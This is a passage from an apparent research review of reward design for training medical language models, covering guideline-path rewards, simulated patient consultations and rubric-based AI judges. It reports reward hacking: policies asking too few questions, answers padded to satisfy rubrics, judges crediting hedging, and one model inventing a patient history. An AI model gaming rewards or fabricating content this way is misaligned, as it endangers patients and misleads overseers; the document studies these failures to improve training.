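Most surprisingly, CRPO's adherence came within 3.1 points of GUIDER's, even though CRPO rewards a layout that resembles clinical reasoning and has no guideline path to compare with. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the gap was only 1.7 points (65.2 against 63.5). Prompting a model to set out the patient's findings in order may be enough to recover most of a short path. The AI judge may also simply score tidy paths higher.

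The results on other benchmarks were more modest. GUIDER scored 22.3 out of 50 on AMEGA-LLM, a set of open-ended clinical cases, compared with 20.5 after training with an answer reward. On RealMedQA, which uses questions about British guidelines, it scored 1.90 out of 5, compared with 1.81. The largest gain, from 1.75 to 2.40 out of 5, came on *CancerGUIDE* (2025). For that benchmark, 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours working out guideline treatment for 121 lung cancer patients. *CancerGUIDE* also uses NCCN guidelines, so it is close to the training material.

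GUIDER beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 12.5 points on MedGUIDE but trailed it by 1.9 to 2.8 points on RealMedQA. MedGUIDE has about 140 questions per tree, so its test questions probably involve trees that also appeared in GUIDER's training data. GUIDER seems to have learned those trees well and gained some broader skill.

### How much the multiple paths help

GUIDER generates several candidates, but it ranks them all by how much of one reference path they cover. Suppose the reference path for a chest-pain case follows the British guideline, and one candidate covers it fully. Another candidate follows the Brazilian guideline and covers only a quarter of the British steps, and the two paths have a word agreement of 0.2. The Brazilian candidate then gets a weight of about 0.02.

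A policy that copied the British candidate would receive process credit of 0.98, while one that copied the Brazilian candidate would receive 0.20. Comparing the Brazilian path directly with the British reference would also have given 0.2, so in a case like this the extra candidates add almost no credit for a valid alternative.

Increasing the number of candidates from one to four raised accuracy from 77.1 to 82.5 and adherence from 70.2 to 73.5. This improvement may come from crediting different valid paths, but more samples also make the reward less noisy and make it more likely that at least one candidate covers the reference well.

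Much of the adherence may come from the controller's imitation of the reference path. In the simpler experiments, imitation raised adherence by 18 points, and adding a path reward afterwards raised it by only 0.3 points. Bhatt and Zitnik don't report a version of GUIDER with imitation but no path reward, which would help to settle this.

Word agreement is also a crude way to compare medical statements. Like the text-overlap scores for free-text answers, it misses synonyms, as Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge. It also treats some different statements as the same, which is probably more dangerous, because the program drops every word of one or two characters before comparing paths. "No metastases" therefore matches "metastases" perfectly, "stage II" matches "stage IV", and a performance status of 1 matches a status of 3. The comparison also ignores the order of the steps.

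The answer reward should catch some of these mistakes, since a model that misread the woman's performance status would often choose a different treatment. The measure also has one advantage over the graph scores in *MedCEG*, which didn't penalise extra claims. Adding irrelevant terms to a GUIDER path lowers the agreement because it increases the number of distinct words.

A language model could compare meanings better. When Chen and colleagues scored paths with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, the scores correlated only moderately with an AI judge's (0.48), while two AI judges' scores correlated at 0.79. But when GPT-5.4 judged adherence, it accepted different wording but was told to compare each path with a single reference path, so it would probably have marked down the Brazilian path as well.

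### Which reward should depend on the other

GUIDER rewards the path only if the answer is right, whereas *MedAgent-R1* rewards the answer only if the evidence supports every claim. The table applies both ideas to guideline paths, with 1 point for a right answer and 0.2 for a sound path. The numbers in brackets are the GRPO advantages if the four responses form a group.

| Response | No gate | Path credit needs a right answer | Answer credit needs a sound path |
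|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound path | 1.2 (+1.18) | 1.2 (+1.17) | 1.2 (+1.71) |
| Right answer, unsound path | 1.0 (+0.78) | 1.0 (+0.81) | 0 (−0.70) |
| Wrong answer, sound path | 0.2 (−0.78) | 0 (−0.99) | 0.2 (−0.30) |
| Wrong answer, unsound path | 0 (−1.18) | 0 (−0.99) | 0 (−0.70) |

GUIDER's gate prevents a policy from earning path points on questions it gets wrong, which was the problem with the format reward in *QuarkMedSearch*. But the reward still reinforces a right answer with an unsound path almost as strongly as one with a sound path. It also scores a careful path that ends in the wrong option the same as a nonsensical one. If every answer in a group is wrong, the policy learns nothing about paths from the reward.

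Making credit for the answer depend on the path fixes the main problem, because a lucky guess no longer earns that credit. But one faulty path score can cancel the credit for a right answer. That risk seems acceptable for citations, where a checker can compare the claim with the cited passage. It would be too great with GUIDER's word agreement, because a correct answer reached through the Brazilian guideline could lose all its credit.

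The better direction probably depends on how much the developer trusts the process score. Nobody seems to have compared the two gates on the same guideline data. The closest evidence is that MedGuideX lost accuracy when judge points were added without a gate, but that experiment had other problems.

### Leaving the rules to a program

If a guideline's rules are complete enough to define a reward, a program can also follow them directly. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model extract the patient's details and a program choose the path. On Chen and colleagues' cases, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's agreement with the guideline's conclusion from 83.2% to 96.3%. On MedGUIDE, accuracy rose only from 68.8% to 69.7% because several options could remain after the program had finished, which is another instance of the path–answer gap.

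The program's output depends on what the model extracts. In lung cancer cases, the program's choice of treatment scenario agreed with the clinicians' plans 67.0% of the time when it received structured facts and calculated the cancer's stage itself. Agreement fell to 24.7% when it received a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model.

*Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) rewards a model for correctly extracting nine facts about a patient with liver cancer, including the size and number of tumours, any spread, and the stage under several staging systems. A program can check these facts without deciding which of several paths is best.

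With GUIDER, no one has to find the right guideline and supply it with each case. However, changing what the model has learned requires more training, while a developer can quickly replace a program's rules.

### When following the guideline is the wrong standard

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several. Xie and Du (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, translated 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors (drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease) into logic and searched for contradictions. They found only 37 pairs of rules that gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients, but another 2,442 pairs that conflicted only for patients who met the conditions of both rules. For example, one rule may recommend the drug for a patient's kidney disease while another advises against it because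 the patient has low blood pressure.

GUIDER assigns each case one guideline and one reference path. If that path came from the kidney guideline, a model could earn the full bonus without mentioning the patient's blood pressure. Language models aren't good at noticing conflicts between guidelines unprompted, and even when Xie and Du asked GPT-5 to identify conflicts in sets of rules, its F1 score was only 0.298. Their system, which used a logic solver, reached 0.861.

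Guidelines on a single topic also disagree. Xie and Du cite an analysis of guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease in which only 44 of 124 groups of related recommendations were consistent. Recommendations vary between countries too, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mainly on US text may default to US thresholds and drugs. Shen and colleagues used only US guidelines to avoid this variation. That gives the training data a consistent standard, but the resulting model could give a doctor in another country the wrong advice.

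Guidelines also go out of date. In 2025 the European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan after the drug's US approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this case to show how a model could keep recommending an outdated treatment. A fluent explanation would make the mistake harder to spot, since the evidence it cited was once valid. A reward based on the older guideline would favour that explanation.

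In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often models choose outdated medical advice. They wrote 721 questions about recommendations that had changed, each with the current and the outdated advice among the options. GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time and the outdated advice 15.1% of the time. Models did worse on more recent guidelines, and their accuracy declined gradually instead of dropping at their training cutoff. Old guidelines are also easy to include in a training set. The two MedGuideX rules that Shen and colleagues examine most closely, on diabetes and urine collection, both come from documents published in 2010.

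The hardest case is a patient for whom the guideline is current and relevant but still wrong. Li and colleagues note that cancer pathways give broad strategies, not advice for individual patients. Their benchmark can't test whether a model recognises an exception, because language models wrote each patient case to fit a path through a decision tree. Li and colleagues also left out trees with loops or ambiguous end points, which are probably where doctors need the most judgement.

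Suppose the woman with lung cancer wants no more chemotherapy and no radiotherapy. Palliative care alone would then be the right plan, but it would be wrong under MedGUIDE's answer key, and GUIDER would give it a reward of 0. A better reward would credit a model for stating the guideline's recommendation, identifying the fact that makes it unsuitable, and proposing an alternative. Someone would still have to judge whether the reason was good enough, and a model might start inventing exceptions if it learned that exceptions earn reward.

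## Rewarding the questions asked before a decision

An exam question supplies every fact the model needs, but a patient might say only that it hurts to urinate. The doctor then has to ask about recent sexual contacts, order a urine culture, decide when there is enough information, and treat. In one test in *ResidencyRL*, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the right diagnosis in 81.3% of cases when it received the full written case, but in only 58.1% when it had to question a simulated patient first.

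A reward for consultations therefore has to cover what to ask, when to stop asking and what to do, but an answer reward scores only the last. If the reward also penalizes questions because they keep a patient waiting, asking fewer may be the easiest way to raise it. The policy can then learn to commit to a decision too early, similar to premature closure in doctors.

### Simulated patients with a known best policy

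In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) studied this using three simulated tasks simple enough for a program to compute the best policy exactly.

| Task | Decision | Findings the model can ask about | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill | Whether to renew, change or refuse a prescription | 12 | 5 |
| Diagnostics | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 |
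| Dosing | How much blood thinner to give | 6 | 3 |

Each patient has a hidden state, such as low, moderate or high risk, and a fixed set of findings that are either present or absent. On each turn the policy either asks about one finding or commits to an action, which ends the consultation. The reward is

R = U(state, action) − 0.03 × number of questions

U is the utility of the action, a number the researchers chose for each combination of action and hidden state. An action with a utility of 0.90 taken after three questions earns 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81.

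Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they know how common each finding is in each state. A program can use these frequencies to calculate how much the next answer would improve the decision on average. The best policy keeps asking while that improvement exceeds the penalty for another question, then commits to a decision. In diagnostics, it asks about 3.9 questions per patient and scores 0.161 more than the best single action applied to everyone, so well-chosen questions improve the score in this task.

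### How the answer reward taught premature commitment

Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, using GRPO and the reward above. In diagnostics, the average reward on new patients rose from 0.251 to 0.285. But the average number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8, further from the ideal of 3.9. The average reward on high-risk patients also fell, from 0.160 to 0.098.

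One high-risk patient had abdominal pain and needed emergency treatment. The best policy asks four questions, chooses emergency treatment and earns 0.83. In 6 of 12 attempts, the trained policy asked one question and admitted the patient to hospital, which earned 0.17. Skipping three questions avoided only 0.09 in penalties.

The way GRPO calculates advantages may help explain why a policy would learn such a bad trade. Suppose all eight rollouts for a low-risk patient choose the right action, with a utility of 0.90. Four ask one question and earn 0.87, and four ask three questions and earn 0.81. After division by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the longer consultations had ended in the wrong action. High-risk patients can teach the policy to ask more, but only if at least one rollout happens to ask enough, and they made up only 2 of the 60 test patients.

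### Giving credit for information

The researchers then added a credit for questions that reduced uncertainty about the hidden state. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the state is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. With three equally likely states, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. An answer that rules out one of them lowers it to ln 2, or 0.69, so the fall is 0.41. The training reward becomes

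R = U(state, action) − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total fall in entropy

The weight λ was 0.2 in diagnostics, so the question would receive a reward of 0.08 and a penalty of 0.03. A repeated question would receive only the penalty.

As written, the formula can also give negative credit. If a worrying answer raises the chance of an emergency from 5% to 50%, entropy rises by 0.49 and the policy loses about 0.10 until further answers reduce the uncertainty. The policy therefore has a reason to follow up a red flag, but it could also have avoided the loss by never asking the question.

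The table shows the results in diagnostics under the original reward, without the information credit. "Near-best" is the share of moderate-risk patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the best policy's reward.

| Training | Average reward | High-risk reward | Near-best, moderate risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| Answer reward | 0.285 | 0.098 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
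| Answer reward and information credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 0.67 | 2.1 |
| Separate phases, best checkpoint | 0.329 | 0.248 | 0.63 | 4.4 |
| Separate phases, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 0.74 | 5.0 |

The improvement for moderate-risk patients is the most convincing result, because it covers 35 patients and three training runs for each of the two rewards. The gain in average reward is small, and the ranges across runs overlap. The credit also didn't restore careful questioning, as the policies trained with it asked an average of only 1.1 to 1.5 questions for high-risk patients.

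The high-risk figures come from two patients. The untrained model and all three policies trained with the information credit could reach a near-best result for one of them. One of the three policies trained on the answer reward alone lost that ability. This is too little data to show that the information credit protects high-risk patients, but the drop in questions under the answer reward doesn't depend on those two patients.

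The last two rows come from a single run of a different method, which trains asking and committing in separate phases. In the asking phase, the policy can't commit and is rewarded for making the hidden state identifiable. The best checkpoint looks good on high-risk patients, but the researchers selected it using the test patients, and its advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The policy also learned to question everyone at length, and the near-best share among low-risk patients fell from 0.48 to 0.04.

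### How much a question should earn

The dosing task shows how sensitive the policy is to λ. A useful question lowers entropy by about 0.33, so it earns a reward of 0.33 × λ and incurs a penalty of 0.03. The reward and penalty balance when λ is about 0.09.

| λ | Net gain from a useful question | Questions | Consultations with one question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.030 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
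| 0.03 | −0.020 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | +0.003 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | +0.036 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

The best policy asks 2.77 questions on average. The trained policy nearly always stopped after one question when the credit for asking was smaller than the penalty, and it asked too many when the credit was more than twice the penalty.

Murphy and Saenz consider a credit of 0.1 the best calibrated setting because its average number of questions is close to the ideal. But 62% of its consultations had only one question, so the rest must have averaged more than five. Its average reward was also lower than with no credit. Part of the reason is that this task leaves little to gain, since the best policy beats the best fixed action by only 0.075. Each setting had only one training run.

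A more basic weakness is that the credit rewards any reduction in uncertainty, even when no possible answer would change the treatment. The researchers suggest that future rewards could instead estimate how likely a question is to change the best action. Both versions require the probability of each hidden state after each answer, which is easy to calculate in a simulator but very hard to know for a real patient.

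### Starting from a model that already asks

Developers usually fine-tune a model on examples before reinforcement learning, and careful examples might keep it from committing to a decision too early. In the refill task, Murphy and Saenz first taught the model to imitate good consultations.

| Training | Average reward | High-risk reward | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
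| Imitation | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Imitation, then answer reward | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Imitation, then answer reward and information credit | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Imitation made the model ask more questions, which helped high-risk patients but was unnecessary for low-risk ones. Reinforcement learning then made it ask fewer. The average reward rose above its original level, while the high-risk reward fell well below it. The information credit only delayed this fall. At an early checkpoint, the high-risk reward was 0.205 with the credit and −0.007 without it.

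The near-best measure did not show the damage. For high-risk patients, it was 100% both after imitation and after reinforcement learning, because it counts a patient as a success if any of 12 attempts goes well. A real patient gets one consultation, but a policy that handles a patient properly only 20% of the time would pass this test 93% of the time.

Reinforcement learning also failed to make up for high-risk cases missing from the imitation data. After the researchers removed 70% of these cases, a diagnostics model trained on the remaining examples averaged 0.337 overall and −0.285 on the 14 high-risk patients in a larger test. Further training with the information credit raised the high-risk average to 0.092, but the overall average fell to 0.236, and the near-best share among high-risk patients fell from 100% to 14%. When the researchers removed all the high-risk examples, the model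 trained by imitation never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning would have had no such choices to reinforce.

The simulated patients are simplified and answer every question truthfully with yes or no. No clinical experts have validated the utilities, and the refill and repair experiments had one run each. The simulator is useful mainly because it gives an exact standard for how much to ask, which no real consultation has.

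### Paying for every answered question

Other researchers use language models to play the patient, which allows freer conversation but makes a good question harder to define. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model called DoctorAgent-RL on a dataset of 8,086 consultations based on real Chinese medical dialogues. Its reward adds three parts:

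- Up to 5 points for the diagnosis and 5 for the recommended treatment, according to how well the words of each match the reference.
- For each question, +1 if the simulated patient answers normally and −2 if the patient refuses to answer.
- A penalty of 2 for each badly formed question and 5 for running out of turns without a diagnosis.

Here each answered question adds one point, whether or not the answer is relevant. A perfect diagnosis and treatment after three answered questions earns 10 + 3 = 13 points, while a half-right diagnosis and treatment after nine earns 5 + 9 = 14.

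Feng and colleagues limit unnecessary questions by giving each training consultation a random budget of 2 to 10 turns and reminding the model how many remain. The model doesn't seem to have padded its consultations much, since a version trained only by imitation asked more questions and scored worse. But the researchers didn't test the reward without the component for asking questions, so it's unclear whether that component helped.

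They also tested the model on 20 real patients, who between them had 15 common types of disease. Its diagnosis exactly matched the reference for 70% of them. Few studies in this area involve real patients, but with only 20 patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

### Learning from questions the model didn't ask

A better reward would depend on what the answer contributes. *PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) has the policy propose four next questions, and a simulated patient with access to the full record answers all of them. A separate frozen model then estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer, and the policy learns to prefer the questions that led to the highest probabilities. The conversation continues with only one of the questions, but the policy learns from all four.

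The table gives averages across four sets of exam-style cases in which the model has to ask for the missing facts.

| Training | Accuracy | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.5% | 1.46 |
| Imitation, then answer reward | 58.7% | 2.25 |
| Imitation, then answer reward and question credit | 63.1% | 1.51 |

Here the answer reward made the model ask more questions, the opposite of what happened in diagnostics and refills. This experiment did not penalize questions, so the policy had no incentive to ask fewer. Answer rewards therefore do not always cause premature commitment, and the penalty for asking a question seems to matter a great deal.

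In a smaller comparison on three of the datasets, accuracy was 49.4% with the answer reward alone, 54.2% when the policy was also rewarded for the question it had asked, and 59.6% when it learned from all four candidate questions. Li and colleagues also found that consultations continuing from the question the frozen model rated highest reached the right diagnosis 65.1% of the time, a modest improvement on the 60.9% for a question chosen at random from the four.

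The scorer takes in the conversation so far and the new answer, but it divides its probability only among the listed answer options, so a question that rules out an emergency may receive little reward if the emergency isn't listed. It also measures only the effect of the next answer, so it can undervalue a question that is useful because of the question it leads to. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which isn't about medicine, addresses this with a lookahead score, computed by completing the conversation several times from the same point and averaging the final rewards. It also caps the immediate credit for information so that one very productive question doesn't dominate the update.

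### When the right treatment is a matter of judgement

Treatment planning is harder to reward than diagnosis because several plans may be reasonable. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente et al., 2026) uses the records of 950 patients. The policy starts with a one-line summary and has five turns to query the record and recommend a first treatment. An AI judge then compares the consultation with the treating oncologist's documented plan and reasoning. It gives up to 5 points each for information gathering, treatment and reasoning, and is supposed to mark down both hasty recommendations and excessive investigation.

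The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this reward with GRPO and with a variant called GDPO. GRPO adds up the scores before it calculates advantages, so a rollout that scores 5 for information and 1 for treatment gets the same advantage as one that scores 1 for information and 5 for treatment, if their reasoning scores match. GDPO calculates an advantage for each score separately and then combines them. Four oncologists also worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules.

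| | Queries per case | Information (0–5) | Treatment (0–5) | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncologists | 9.4 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 0.573 |
| Llama with GRPO | 4.6 | 2.65 | 3.21 | 0.537 |
| Llama with GDPO | 11.3 | 2.93 | 3.38 | 0.600 |
| GPT-5.2, no extra training | 37.8 | 2.97 | 2.95 | 0.544 |

The policy asked half as much as the oncologists when the algorithm combined the scores one way, and slightly more when it combined the same scores another way. Each version was trained only once, so some of that difference could be chance.

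GPT-5.2 made four times as many queries as the oncologists and got almost the same score for information gathering, so the judge's penalty for excessive investigation can't have been very strong. The simulated record is also flawed because it always returns the closest matching entry, even when the requested fact is missing, so the policy never encounters a reply that a test wasn't done. The oncologists' own treatment score of 2.91 suggests that matching one colleague's past decision is a poor measure of skill.

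### Patients who hold something back

*ResidencyRL* trained on longer consultations, some of which depend on a fact the simulated patient won't volunteer. In one, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips and says she takes "a blood pressure pill". She names the drug, lisinopril, only if the doctor asks what it is. Lisinopril can cause dangerous swelling, so the diagnosis and treatment both depend on that question.

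One-ninth of the main reward depends on taking a thorough history, including medicines, exposures and social circumstances. In another set of cases, with difficult or misleading patients, the model loses 2 points on a scale from −3 to 3 if it misses a critical question. To discourage too many questions, a penalty begins at 30 turns and reaches 1 point at 40. Without this penalty, the model asked about every possible symptom instead of pursuing likely explanations.

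With these rewards, the median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23. After training, the policy missed a critical question in 43.5% of the difficult cases, down from 65.5%, and a warning sign in 31.5%, down from 45.5%. These figures came from the same judge that supplied the reward, but clinicians who compared consultations without knowing which model was which preferred the trained model's information gathering in 90.7% of cases.

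One of those comparisons shows how committing to a decision too early can harm the rest of a consultation. A patient had symptoms of a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. The original model rightly advised emergency care but stopped asking questions almost at once, then invented a medical history to complete its notes. The trained model first asked about risk factors and family history, without meaningfully delaying the same advice.

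## Rubrics and AI judges as the source of reward

*ResidencyRL* and the colon cancer study both used an AI judge to score consultations against written criteria. The same kind of reward can work for almost any medical task, including those with no answer key or guideline path. An expert or a language model writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. An AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the weighted sum becomes the reward.

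### Scoring two responses with a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models this way on medical and science questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer is about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

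The table applies their rubric to two invented responses. Response A recommends the safe dose and explains it, but shows no arithmetic. Response B does the arithmetic correctly and then recommends all 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | Yes | No |
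| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose for safety | 3 | No | First half only |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 3 | No | Yes |
| Says the results show severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | No | Yes |
| Fails to mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 | No | Yes |

Response A gets credit for the formula because it quotes the result, 780 mEq, without the working. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward that handles both signs:

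R = (positive weights met + negative weights avoided) / total of all weights, ignoring signs

A gets (5 + 5 + 4 + 1) / 23 = 0.65 and B gets (5 + 3 + 2) / 23 = 0.43. Without the formula, A would also get 0.43, although its advice would be just as safe. If the judge credited B for the half-met criterion, B would get 0.57 and beat that shorter version of A.

For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual weights with fixed ones: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With these weights, the shorter A scores 0.49 and B scores 0.38, but the same lenient mark would raise B to 0.51, above A. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which avoids setting weights by hand.

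### HealthBench as a test and a training target

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 as a test with 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by physicians. Researchers soon began training models on it too. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 conversations for testing and used about 3,500 of the others to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
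| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics when the model writing them had a reference answer. That makes the method cheap enough to use widely. The researchers built a set of about 20,000 medical questions with AI-written rubrics. In a separate test, removing the AI-written pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, so they seemed to add nothing. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it's hard to predict which mistakes a model will make.

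*Health-SCORE* (2026) replaces the physicians' criteria with a reusable set, and a program selects the relevant ones for each prompt.

Li and colleagues used written criteria at a larger scale to train Alibaba's QuarkMed, as one of several rewards. A "general verifier" scored responses against written principles, mainly rules about style and content, while other reward models scored honesty and helpfulness. After this stage, the model averaged 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for DeepSeek-R1. It did better on honesty (2.40 against 2.24 out of 3) and slightly worse on comprehensiveness (2.56 against 2.60). The rewards were used together, so it's unclear how much the written principles contributed.

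### Longer answers that bury the decision

A model's HealthBench score can rise while its advice gets worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on AI-written medical rubrics and scored it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physician-consensus criteria, which check key decisions such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

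The trained model's answers were four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. In another case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning moved the reward by about 1 point, so the effects of the needless test and the deleted advice are within the noise. A policy can therefore increase its reward by naming another relevant item, even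 if it leaves out the most important advice.

### Criteria met in words only

An AI judge can also reward hedging. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a patient who asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and whether the schedule depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

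They tested how common this is with 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything a given criterion required and left the general statements. The judge GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. The test assumes GPT-5.5 removed all the relevant content, but the rates are high enough that a few incomplete deletions wouldn't change the conclusion.

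An AI judge can reverse an update by giving a response credit for something it doesn't contain. Suppose four rollouts get rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.2 of the first reward is credit given by mistake. GRPO gives the first rollout an advantage of +1.73. With the correct reward of 0.4, its advantage would be −1.73.

### Gains that other judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with two judges, the cheap GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, a panel of three frontier models checked the criteria that the judge had newly begun to mark as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

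The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit for criteria that a response only partly met, as with Response B. They also inferred content that a response never stated and accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, whereas with GPT-OSS-120B they kept rising until training ended. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for both training and testing, so their HealthBench gains may be partly an artefact of the judge.

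Training with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, didn't solve the whole problem. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% and 23%. It's much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways an answer could mislead.

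The evidence of gaming is also limited because language models did the judging in all of these experiments. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges working without a rubric both preferred the untrained model on medical prompts, one 66% of the time and the other 94%. Training seems to have made the answers worse, but how much worse is uncertain.

### Penalising padding and errors

The obvious fixes are to add negative criteria, give them more weight, or update the rubric as the policy changes. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares these fixes with its own reward, FORK. Coverage is the weighted share of criteria met, and precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model to the untrained one.

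| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Length (untrained = 1) | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | 1.0 | – |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 3.1% |
| General criteria on necessity and accuracy added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 3.5 | 4.3% |
| More weight on negative criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 3.7 | 8.5% |
| Rubric updated during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 3.6 | 10.6% |
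| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 1.5 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 1.5 | 68.0% |

The obvious fixes barely helped. FORK worked much better because it combines coverage and precision so that neither can make up for a very low score on the other:

R = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision)

A response with 90% coverage and 30% precision scores 0.45, while one with 70% of each scores 0.70. To decide which sentences are necessary, FORK gives each criterion one unit of credit and divides it among the sentences that address it. Five sentences that all advise drinking fluids each get a fifth of a unit, and sentences with too little credit count as padding.

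This could cause trouble in medicine because a sentence that matches no criterion gets no credit, so a useful warning that the rubric's author forgot would lower the reward. Simply having the judge pick the better response did almost as well in the last column, so FORK's main advantage over that method is its higher coverage.

### Grouping criteria and checking for evidence

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a different remedy, ProRubric, which puts related criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit if the clause applies.

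In the bicarbonate example, suppose the dose, its explanation and the warning about overcorrection form one group, and the other four criteria form another. Response A gets 0.43. A strict judge gives Response B 0 because it meets only half of one criterion, but a lenient judge still gives it 0.57.

ProRubric raised the score on the consensus criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping the original criteria without rewriting them gave 34.9, and having the judge score the whole list at once gave 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter gave only 27.1. Some newer benchmarks adjust for length, including HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinician queries that *InclusionMed* (2026) uses. Adjusting for length should discourage padding, but the result for shorter answers suggests it won't restore the missing decisions.

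A model fine-tuned to imitate example responses released with the rubrics scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, higher than any model trained with these rewards, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. However, its MedQA accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.5%, while ProRubric's hardly changed.

Fan and Yoon instead try to prevent the judge from giving credit for missing content. Their judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Between training stages, they also reword ambiguous criteria and give more weight to the types of criteria that the policy often fails.

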